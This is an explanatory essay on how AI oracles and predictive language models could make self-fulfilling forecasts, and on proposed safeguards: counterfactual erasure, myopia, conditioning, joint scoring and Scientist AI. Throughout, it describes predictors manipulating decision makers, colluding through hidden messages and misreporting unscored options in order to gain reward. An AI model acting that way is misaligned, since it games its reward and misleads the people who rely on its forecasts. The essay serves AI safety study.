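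Armstrong also suggested estimating how much a prediction could influence events by getting two forecasts from the predictor, one with $e$ in the history and one without. For the bank, these would be 20% and the fixed point of 50%, and the gap is a clear warning of influence. But a small gap doesn't show that a prediction has little influence. If depositors who heard nothing were as nervous as after a 50% forecast, both forecasts would be 50%, but announcing 84% would still raise the bank's chance of failure to 70.4%. Getting the forecast without $e$ also means running the kind of predictor that the design was meant to replace, so people would have to be careful about who reads that forecast.

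### Influence that erasure doesn't stop

Hiding an oracle's answer blocks only the influence that the answer itself would have. An oracle might still affect the world by exploiting a fault in its own computer, or by tampering with the program that records whether the bank failed. Critics complained that the design assumes a box secure against a superintelligence, when building such a box was a large part of the original problem. They added that nobody could check the hidden answers for signs of tampering, because under the design nobody may look at them. Christiano replied to Dai that gradient descent wouldn't reinforce tampering, but there could still be an inner optimizer that pursues a good score by any means.

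It is easier to imagine a language model with tools influencing the outcome by means other than its forecast. One example is the forecaster that spreads a rumour and then forecasts a 98% chance of failure. If an erasure hides only the forecast, the rumour still starts the run, and the hidden forecast gets an excellent score of −0.02. The erasure would also have to hide everything the system had posted.

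Armstrong has a more general formula for systems that can act. Let $b$ stand for the routes of influence that the designer wants to rule out, with possible values $\beta_i$, and let $\hat{a}$ be a default action such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i P(b=\beta_i \mid \hat{a}, h_{n-1})\;\mathbb{E}\big[S(o_n,a)\mid b=\beta_i,\, a,\, h_{n-1}\big].$$

The probabilities of the $\beta_i$ are those that would hold if the system did nothing, so it gains nothing by changing them. If $b$ is everything depositors read, the system can't benefit from a forecast or a rumour, but if $b$ covers only newspapers, it can still benefit from a rumour on social media. The designer has to anticipate every way the system could influence depositors, and the system needs enough data to estimate the probabilities.

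GPT-style models also write their answers one token at a time, often while people watch. An oracle might therefore influence events with the first half of its answer and be scored on the second half. In a forum exchange, a commenter imagined an oracle that starts to answer, waits for another AI to be built and take over the world, and then finishes. A more ordinary example would be a model that writes three alarming paragraphs about a bank before it gives a number. The operators can prevent this by withholding all the text, including any written reasoning, until the answer is complete and the random device has produced its result. The commenter thought that relying on people not to peek was a fragile way to prevent a catastrophe.

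Dai considered it wrong or misleading to call the design safe, and listed several problems that erasure doesn't address. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will take control of its training signal, and give answers that suit the future controller. An oracle that can only approximate human behaviour might predict the behaviour of someone human-like but with non-human values, which is worrying if people ask it what a research team would have written.

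### Oracles that care about the next question

People read 99% of the answers, and those answers affect what they ask next. An oracle that optimized for its future scores could use its answers to influence later questions. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle maximizing its total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimizing its total error does best with no questions.

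Suppose that announcing 84% instead of 20% would alarm the regulator into asking easier questions. The oracle loses about 1 nat if the program scores the lie. If the lie makes each later question 0.02 nats easier, the total gain exceeds that loss after 51 questions. Making erasures rarer doesn't change this much, because it reduces the expected loss from the lie and the expected gain from the easier questions by the same factor.

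Armstrong's answer was to make the oracle myopic. It works in separate episodes, gets its reward by the end of each episode, and should care only about the current one. When a commenter asked whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate, the reply was that the designers choose the reward, so they can make it episodic. Choosing the reward doesn't settle what kind of oracle training would produce.

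Dai and Hubinger discussed whether an oracle would care about later questions in the comments on Dai's post. Dai thought gradient descent would probably remove any such concern, because some of the network's parameters would presumably control how far ahead it planned, and planning less far ahead would lower the loss on the current question. Hubinger was less sure. Reinforcement learning relies on a strict boundary at the end of each episode, and he thought a simple agent in the real world, where no such boundary exists, might naturally care about what happened after the episode.

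Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, but say that nobody knows how to make this more likely or how to check for it. They are mostly discussing training on historical data, where predictions don't affect later questions, so training never reveals whether an oracle is farsighted. Random erasures make a myopic oracle somewhat more likely, because a false answer given to get easier questions later lowers the oracle's score whenever the program scores that answer.

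### Short lists of answers

Armstrong paired the counterfactual oracle with the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose its answer from a short list. People read its answers and it is scored in the ordinary way, so it still has an incentive to influence the outcome. The short list offers protection because an oracle that can only answer "A" or "B" can't write a persuasive essay or the source code of another AI.

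For example, a funder might have a million AI safety projects to choose from. The oracle names one, and the funder supports it along with another picked at random. After a year, the oracle gets a reward if the funder judges that the oracle's choice did better. Picking one project out of a million takes about 20 bits of information (20 yes-or-no choices), far less than a page of text.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions, because even a one-bit answer can start a bank run. Suppose the oracle can say only "will fail" or "will survive", and depositors treat these as forecasts of a 100% and a 0% chance of failure. The bank then fails 80% of the time after "will fail" and survives 80% of the time after "will survive". Both answers are equally accurate, so rewarding accuracy does not favor the one that saves the bank.

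Longer answers need more bits, and splitting those bits between oracles creates a new danger. Two oracles could each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer, choosing from 32 options instead of 1,024. This is fine if users can check the first half before asking for the second. But if they can only check the whole answer, each oracle could contribute half of a harmful message and both could benefit from its effects.

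### Several oracles at once

Counterfactual oracles can also interfere with one another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own prediction, while accounting for people seeing the other oracle's prediction.

Suppose two such oracles forecast the same bank, each with its own random device. When one forecast is erased, depositors will almost always have read the other. If the other forecast is $q$, the erased one should be about $0.2 + 0.6q$, and the same goes in reverse. Both conditions hold only if both forecasts are 50%, the fixed point that a single public forecaster would have reached. This happens even though neither oracle has any reason to influence depositors.

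If both firms used the same random device, it would hide both answers at once and each oracle would predict 20%. That requires rivals to cooperate, and it works only if the oracles' forecasts also assume that no other oracle is publishing elsewhere.

Two oracles that reason alike might both announce 84% instead of settling on 50%. If they do, the bank has a 70.4% chance of failing when one oracle's forecast is hidden, and that oracle's average score is −0.665, compared with −0.693 if both announce 50%. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would not stay at 84%. If the other oracle kept its forecast at 84%, the first could improve its score to −0.607 by announcing 70.4%. The other would then move to 62.2%, and they would keep lowering their forecasts until both reached 50%. But an oracle might reason that a similar system facing the same question will make the same choice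 it does, so 84% would give it a better score than 50%. Philosophers call the first kind of reasoning causal decision theory, and Rubi and Johannes call the alternative acausal. They warn that acausal reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia, since an oracle that cares only about the present question may still give answers that help its past and future copies because it expects them to do the same for it.

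In the most extreme scenario, each oracle hides in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other oracle. An oracle's own reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer, so it gives up almost none by doing this. Making one oracle use causal decision theory doesn't solve the problem. If the other oracle is firmly committed to sending the harmful message, the causal oracle's best response may be to send one too.

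One proposed remedy makes an oracle assume that it, and anything that reasons like it, will give some default answer. The oracle works out how the others would respond to that, then picks its own best answer as though its choice had no bearing on theirs. In the bank example, it would assume that it stays silent, conclude that the other oracle will say 20%, and so say 32%. If the other oracle predicted this, it would say 39.2%, which would make the real chance 43.5% and the 32% forecast wrong. The oracle accepts errors like this in return for refusing every deal. The proposal comes with the warning that this is a poor way for an agent to make decisions in general, and that a system that reasoned this way would try to design successors that didn't.

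All this requires oracles that understand each other in detail, and the version with hidden AI designs requires far more than that. But the drift to 50% requires only two forecasters who each take account of what the other has published.

The same thing can happen with a single oracle if its users repeat their questions. As Rubi and Johannes note, people who lose an answer to an erasure will probably ask again, perhaps in different words. At a 1% erasure rate, the second attempt nearly always works. If the regulator publishes that answer, the program scores the hidden forecast on a bank whose depositors have read a nearly identical one. The oracle's forecast moves to 50% if she always asks again, and to about 28.6% if she does so half the time.

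A commenter on the original proposal suggested having the oracle assume that erasures will hide all its future answers too. But three erasures in a row would happen only one time in a million, and a regulator who kept getting no answer might start behaving very oddly. The oracle's answers would then describe a world shaped by that behavior. Preventing people from asking again seemed better.

### When the oracle goes quiet

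A forecast about the world without forecasts becomes less useful as people come to depend on forecasts, because withholding even one can make that world unusual. If depositors are used to seeing a forecast every month, they may take its absence as bad news. Suppose a missing forecast raises the bank's chance of failure to 40%. The oracle will announce 40%, which is correct for the world where the forecast is hidden, but once people have read it, the real chance will be 44%.

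The oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world with an important question would still want an oracle, so they would probably build one. That oracle would also assume it didn't exist and would predict a world with a third, and so on, until the chain reached a fixed point or the first oracle ran out of computing power. Predicting a world where nobody can build oracles would stop this, but that world may be too different from ours for the predictions to be much use. They might still include useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI. Developers also can't train an oracle to make these predictions, because no random device can put a question into a world where oracles are impossible.

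A commenter suggested imagining instead that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People would then have no reason to build another one. Rubi and Johannes suggest a more practical approach: replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed probabilities. If the simpler oracle always gave 10%, the counterfactual oracle would predict 26%, the bank's chance of failure after a published forecast of 10%.

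Developers could train this version by publishing the simple forecast whenever an erasure hid the oracle's own. Depositors would always see a forecast, and the oracle's answer would still have no effect on the outcome it was scored on. The developers could also use the oracle's previous answer as the stand-in. Starting from 20%, its forecasts would be 32%, 39.2%, 43.5% and so on towards 50%. This would produce forecasts that stay true after publication without rewarding the oracle for steering the outcome. If the bank had several fixed points, though, the developers' choice of the first stand-in would determine what happened to the bank.

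### What erasure would add to a language model

Pretraining wouldn't benefit from erasures. Human authors wrote the corpus without seeing the network's predictions, so every prediction is already hidden, and the network can learn from every token instead of only one answer in a hundred. Erasures also wouldn't help forecasting models trained on past events, or live training in which nobody sees the forecasts.

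This training includes no cases in which a prediction could have affected the outcome. Rubi and Johannes stress that several kinds of oracle would therefore do equally well in it. One kind reports its honest estimate and another works out which report will score best, but on old data the two reports are always the same. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest kind, because both kinds have to estimate the probabilities but only the second has to do anything further with them. They also warn that predicting a hidden world isn't enough by itself, since someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman can answer about the fictional world and still choose the answer that will impress their friends.

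Random erasures would add the missing kind of training example, in which the model predicts that people will read its forecast but then gets a score that readers couldn't have affected. If the model gave 84% whenever it predicted an audience, it would lose a full nat each time the program scored it, and the update would make that forecast less likely. A model trained only on a fixed corpus could change its forecasts once it had evidence that training was over, but under random erasure no such evidence exists when the model has to answer.

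This works only while developers keep updating the model. If they have frozen it, randomly withholding some answers would still be a useful experiment. Banks whose forecasts were hidden would fail 20% of the time and the others 32%, and this gap directly measures the effect of publication. The gap would reach twice its standard error after about 45 hidden forecasts, or 4,500 questions at a 1% erasure rate. The regulator would learn whether she should publish the forecasts, but not why the model chose them.

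A developer might also tell the model in its prompt that nobody will see the answer, to get a forecast of what would happen if nobody were warned. The developer can still read every answer, but this method depends on the model continuing the text as if the statement were true.

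## Conditioned prompts, conditional questions and competing predictors

Telling a model that nobody will read its answer is much easier than hiding one answer in a hundred. As a precaution for his self-unaware oracle, Steven Byrnes suggested going further and asking about a world with no oracle in it. People would ask, for example, how someone would most likely discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease if no advanced AI existed. The system could answer without considering what its answer might cause, because nobody in that world reads it. Byrnes also expected the answers to be less alien than the plans of a system pursuing a goal. This approach is somewhat awkward, since people can't simply tell such a system to do something or to find a clearer way to explain itself.

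A prompt can encourage a language model to predict such a world but can't guarantee that it will.

### Why a prompt can't fix the situation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a capable language model as predicting what a set of cameras will show. The cameras are the process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training text. Conditioning means giving the model some text and having it predict what would come next if that text had appeared in its corpus. The model has to infer what kind of world would have produced the text, including its past. For example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was presumably there yesterday.

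A prompt is therefore evidence about a situation. Users can choose what the cameras show, but not what is true behind them. Take the bank that has a 20% chance of failing if depositors see no forecast and a 50% chance if they see the honest fixed point. A prompt says that nobody published a forecast. Suppose such statements are true in 90% of the documents that contain them, and a 50% forecast was circulating in the other 10%. A good predictor should then put the chance of failure at

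$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 23\%.$$

Insisting on the point in capital letters might even raise this figure, if documents that do so tend to be less reliable.

Hubinger and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a report that claimed to contain a solution. The attribution to ARC changed which document seemed likely, but it did not make the report's claim more trustworthy.

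They also asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. These were informal tests of old models, but they illustrate how a request for next year's newspaper could produce a present-day writer's fiction about next year.

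Conditioning becomes dangerous when the requested text is very unlikely. Suppose a prompt contains the start of an article, dated next year, in which researchers announce that they have cured Alzheimer's without any help from AI. The model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people producing this article honestly, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a powerful, hostile AI already existing and planting exactly this article. The odds are then ten to one that the hostile AI wrote it, so a model that predicts accurately will continue the article as that AI would, even if the model itself is neither hostile nor especially clever.

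Adding details about a world without AI doesn't solve the problem if a hidden AI could fake those details too. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditions on the future can't push the probability of a hidden AI below the probability that one already exists. They suggest asking for less, and only for work that people could plausibly have done. For the bank, a small chance of predicting the wrong world adds three points to the forecast. That chance matters far more for the ambitious scientific questions that make oracles attractive.

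### When the answer depends on the answer

Hubinger and colleagues include, among the hazards of conditioning, cases where a model's output depends on its prediction of its own output. In the simplest case, a model recognizes the text it is given as its own writing and tries to predict what it will output next. Any continuation is then correct, because the model will output whatever it predicts. They expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons, since such a model would be useless.

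A model's answer can also matter because people in the world it is predicting may read it and act on it, as the bank's depositors do. Other AI systems in that world may predict what the model would say and act on their prediction, even if nobody ever sees the actual answer.

Historical text doesn't train a model either to consider or to ignore how its own predictions affect outcomes, but the model might learn to imitate the many people in that text who reason about the effects of their forecasts. It could adjust its prediction for its own effect a few times and then use some default guess, which isn't necessarily dangerous, though the default would be hard to know. It could also search for a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays accurate after its own effect is included, or for a prediction near one that makes the outcome easier to predict.

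Hubinger and colleagues argue that relying on people to refuse to act on forecasts of disaster would favour forecasts of futures that merely look good, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. A forecast of a bad outcome can also come true even when nobody wants it to. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, even though they would all prefer the price to rise.

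They consider three remedies:

- **A world without predictors.** The prompt could say that people ignored the model, but people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the statement suggests that something odd is going on. It is more plausible that people agreed to let a random device decide whether to look, and the device told them not to. This turns the counterfactual oracle's erasure into a line of text.
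- **The past.** A prediction can't affect events that are already over. The developers could ask about the period between the end of the training data and the model's creation, or about an alternative history.
- **Consequence-blindness.** The developers could try to train a predictor that never considers how a prediction affects its own chance of being right.

The random device helps less as its result becomes rarer. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the device to show "don't look". If an unrigged device shows this one time in a hundred, a prompt reporting that result raises the probability of rigging to about 9%. If an unrigged device shows it one time in a million, the probability rises to 99.9%. Other predictors are also a problem, because they may still be predicting what the model would have output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the prompt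 probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all.

Predicting the past is safer than predicting the future, but some risk remains, and it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know about next month. The model has evidence that somebody built it, so it might skew every alternative history towards its own creation. If similar models existed in the period it is predicting, it might also treat their answers as matching its own, and select a prediction that would come true because they gave it.

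Consequence-blindness would address the cause directly, but it is hard to define because a prediction can have effects through readers, other AI systems, copies that reason alike and the questions people ask next. Hubinger and colleagues don't know whether ordinary training would favour a predictor that is blind to all of these effects.

### Asking about each choice

A regulator who is going to act on the oracle's answer can instead ask what would happen under each action she might take. Once the question specifies the action, the answer can't change the outcome by changing what she does.

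The list of actions has to be detailed enough that a forecast can't affect the outcome through a choice the list leaves out. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. In the bank example, the regulator's options would have to include what she tells depositors, since depositors may react to a published forecast whatever else she does.

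Conditional questions create a new problem, because only the forecast about the chosen option can be checked against what happens. Suppose a merger gives a failing bank a 50% chance of surviving and an emergency loan gives it a 25% chance. The regulator will choose whichever option the oracle rates higher, and the oracle gets a logarithmic score for its forecast about that option. The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010).

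| Report on the merger | Report on the loan | Regulator's choice | Real chance of survival | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Merger | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | Loan | 25% | −0.562 |

The oracle scores better by making the merger look worse than it is. The merger then never happens, so the false forecast about it is never scored, and the forecast for the loan is perfectly accurate. The oracle will look well calibrated in the regulator's records, even though its false forecast has halved the bank's chance of survival.

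The intensive care unit example has the same weakness. If the oracle is honest about both options, the doctors give the extra care and the oracle's score averages −0.500. If it claims that the care would raise the risk of death above 90%, the doctors withhold the care, and the oracle's accurate forecast for untreated patients earns an average score of −0.325.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this for a single oracle if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule that gave extra points when the bank survived could fall outside the theorem, but the designer would then have to put a value on every outcome, and much of the appeal of an oracle was not having to do that.

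The regulator can also avoid this problem by choosing at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing each score by the probability of the option she chose. If an option had a one in a hundred chance, its score counts a hundred times as much when she does choose it. The oracle's expected score is then the sum of its expected scores on all the options, whichever one it persuades her to prefer, so it does best by predicting honestly. But she has to be willing to take terrible options occasionally and has to know the exact probabilities she used. If those probabilities are tiny, training needs an enormous amount of data.

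### Paying predictors to beat each other

Rubi Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and score each one against the others. If the regulator takes action $a$, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

where $n$ is the number of predictors, $p_{i,a}$ is predictor $i$'s report for that action, $q_a$ is the real probability and $s$ is a strictly proper score such as the logarithmic one. The scores of all the predictors add up to zero. An easily predicted outcome raises everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains by bringing it about.

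The regulator also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the regulator judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the option that looks best. Suppose one predictor falsely says that the merger has a 20% chance of saving the bank, and the other honestly says 50%. The regulator uses the 50% forecast and chooses the merger. On average, the liar scores −0.916 and the honest predictor scores −0.693. Subtracting the rival's score from each leaves the liar with −0.223 and the honest predictor with +0.223.

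If both predictors give the merger 20%, she chooses the loan and both score zero. But either predictor could then gain 0.223 by reporting the merger's true probability, so agreement on the false figure isn't stable. Overstating a bad option's chances doesn't work either, because she will choose that option and see the result.

By Hudson's theorem, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium under this scoring and decision rule, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the regulator takes the option she would prefer if she knew the real probabilities, and every predictor reports honestly about that option. Predictors gain nothing by lying about the rejected options but have no strict reason to be honest about them. If the regulator chooses at random among the options she finds acceptable, predictors have to be honest about all of the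 acceptable options, and she never has to risk a disastrous one.

*Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that only zero-sum rules of this form can provide the guarantee while treating all outcomes alike, so the guarantee is unlikely to arise by accident. Long lists of options are manageable, since a regulator can find the best of 1,024 rescue plans in ten comparisons by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining plans to keep.

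Hudson tested the idea on small simulated problems with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly generated neural network set the real probabilities, and a simulated decision maker was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. During training, the gradient included each prediction's effect on the decision, so that the models could learn to manipulate the decision.

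Without competition, the predictors steered the decision maker towards predictable actions, and so became the most accurate on whichever action it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences were statistically significant.

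In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model eliminated the manipulation faster and more completely than simply taking away the incentive did.

Training a model to compete against a frozen copy of itself is almost the same as applying the stop-gradient in ordinary training on live outcomes. The copy scores the same as the model on each action, so the model gains nothing by changing which action the decision maker takes. It can gain only by better predicting the outcomes of the likely actions. The competition therefore adds little for a model trained by ordinary gradient descent. It should matter more with reinforcement learning or selection among models, where training optimizes the score itself.

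### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Predictors that care only about their scores can't gain as a group, because their scores always total zero. Some cooperation among them even helps, because one predictor can't always correct a shared error alone. Suppose there are three predictors and the regulator goes by their average forecast. The merger would save the bank 80% of the time and the loan 60%, but all three forecast 5% for the merger and 60% for the loan. Even if one of them raised its merger forecast to 100% and cut its loan forecast to zero, the averages would be 37% for the merger and 40% for the loan, and the regulator would still choose the loan.

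Two of the predictors can change her decision by acting together. If both report their honest 80% for the merger and lower their prediction for the loan to 50%, the averages become 55% for the merger and 53% for the loan. She then chooses the merger, and each of the two gains about 0.95 at the third predictor's expense. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves in general that the good outcome is restored when groups of predictors can act together.

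Zero-sum scoring doesn't protect against predictors that have goals other than their score. If two predictors share the goal of making the bank fail, they can both understate the merger's prospects without lowering their scores. Each could gain by departing from the shared report, but neither has to. Identical copies are a problem even without such a goal. If a predictor reasons that its copy will give the same report, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so the scoring gives it no incentive to be truthful.

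Unequal knowledge is a more ordinary threat, since the theorem assumes that every predictor knows the real probabilities. Suppose the merger has a 60% chance of saving the bank and the loan has only a 5% chance. One predictor knows this, but its rival honestly believes the chances are 40% for the merger and 50% for the loan. If the informed predictor tells the truth, the regulator relies on its 60% forecast and chooses the merger, and the informed predictor outscores its rival by 0.08 on average.

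If the informed predictor instead gives the merger 45%, the rival's 50% for the loan is the highest forecast, so the regulator chooses the loan. The informed predictor gave an honest forecast of 5% for the loan and outscores its rival by 0.49. Its deliberately false forecast for the merger is never scored, and the bank's chance of survival drops from 60% to 5%. A predictor no longer gains by making the world predictable, but it can gain by leading the decision maker to the option its rival is most wrong about.

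A more capable competing predictor might detect the disagreement and revise its forecast, and two predictions from one model will rarely be this far apart. In Hudson's experiments, moderate differences between the predictions didn't lead to dishonesty. But the example is a reason not to pair a strong model with a much weaker one. Hudson leaves a theorem for predictors with unequal knowledge to future work.

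### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues proposed a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI. Like the intern in the Predict-O-Matic parable, they recognized that even a purely predictive AI may be able to choose among self-fulfilling answers. They also warned against making long-term accuracy the AI's goal.

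*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later set out a more detailed design. The predictor learns from a fixed data set to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence in that data. Most of the data record who claimed what, and the predictor has to judge separately whether each claim is true. Developers may not use anything that happens after deployment to reward the predictor or to choose between versions of it, which would rule out keeping whichever forecaster has the best live record.

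The predictor also has to distinguish an observation from an intervention. If it reads that someone published a 98% chance of bank failure, it may infer that the bank was already in trouble. If the question instead specifies that the operators set the published number to 98%, it should not revise its estimate of the bank's earlier condition, and should predict only what would happen next. Ordinary prompts don't let users control which way a language model treats the number.

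Before publishing a number $q$, a separate program called the scaffold checks whether it satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \operatorname{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of the probability of $y$ given $x$, $\tilde{Q}$ is the published answer, and "do" marks an intervention. A number that passes is a fixed point. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 30% and 98%, the scaffold would find all three and choose one by explicit rules that people can audit. Under a rule to choose the least harmful one, for example, it would publish 10%. Someone still has to decide what happens to the bank, but that decision is now made in a written rule instead of inside a neural network.

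If no fixed point exists, the scaffold may publish the number that comes closest to being one, which can be a poor choice. In the deposit insurance example, that number is just under 50%, which leaves the bank uninsured with a 60% chance of failing. Publishing 50% would be less accurate but would cut the risk to 5%.

A guardrail is meant to catch harmful answers by comparing the risk of harm after publishing with the risk after staying silent. The bank has a 20% chance of failing if no forecast is published and a 50% chance after the honest forecast, so publishing raises the log-odds of failure, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.39. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold the forecast. If silence alarmed depositors and raised the risk to 40%, the increase from publishing would be only 0.41, and the guardrail would allow the forecast. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer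 is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

Indifference to consequences can be defined as a kind of symmetry. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the actual probability, so the predictor could steer the number. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer it towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A bank's failure and its survival differ in too many ways for this sort of symmetry to offer much protection.

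The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts. The other is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. If a harm needed 10,000 independent errors, each present in 1% of predictors, the share would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that real errors needn't be independent.

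The theorem therefore barely applies to a bank run, which a single forecast can cause. For such cases, the design relies on the scaffold and the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one safeguard to use alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### What training can supply

Developers already know how to train a model on fixed data and keep the results of deployment out of its updates, because ordinary pretraining works that way, but all of these designs require more than that.

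Conditioning works only if the model keeps predicting what would have appeared in its training corpus, even when it can tell that it is reading a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues say that this depends on which solutions training favours, and that they are quite uncertain about it. They consider pretraining relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and hope that tools for inspecting networks can deal with the remaining risk. They are less sure that their account applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, which include the assistants people mostly consult in 2026.

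Joint scoring is easy to program, but the theorem applies to predictors that have reached an equilibrium, and training doesn't always reach one. Scoring a chosen option also requires a real decision and an observed outcome. The evidence so far comes from simulations with eight actions. Unequal knowledge becomes a bigger problem when the options are as complicated as rescuing a bank.

Scientist AI is the most demanding proposal. Bengio and colleagues specify what separating claims from facts must achieve but don't provide a finished method, and their accuracy results assume ever more data and computing power. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, although they suggest fine-tuning one as an experiment. Testers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

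The distinction between reading a forecast and setting one is the most practical part. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. For banks, developers would need records of cases in which depositors were randomly shown no forecast, a low one or a high one. A model trained on enough of these records could learn directly how depositors respond to forecasts, and the regulator could ask it what each possible announcement would do before she made one.
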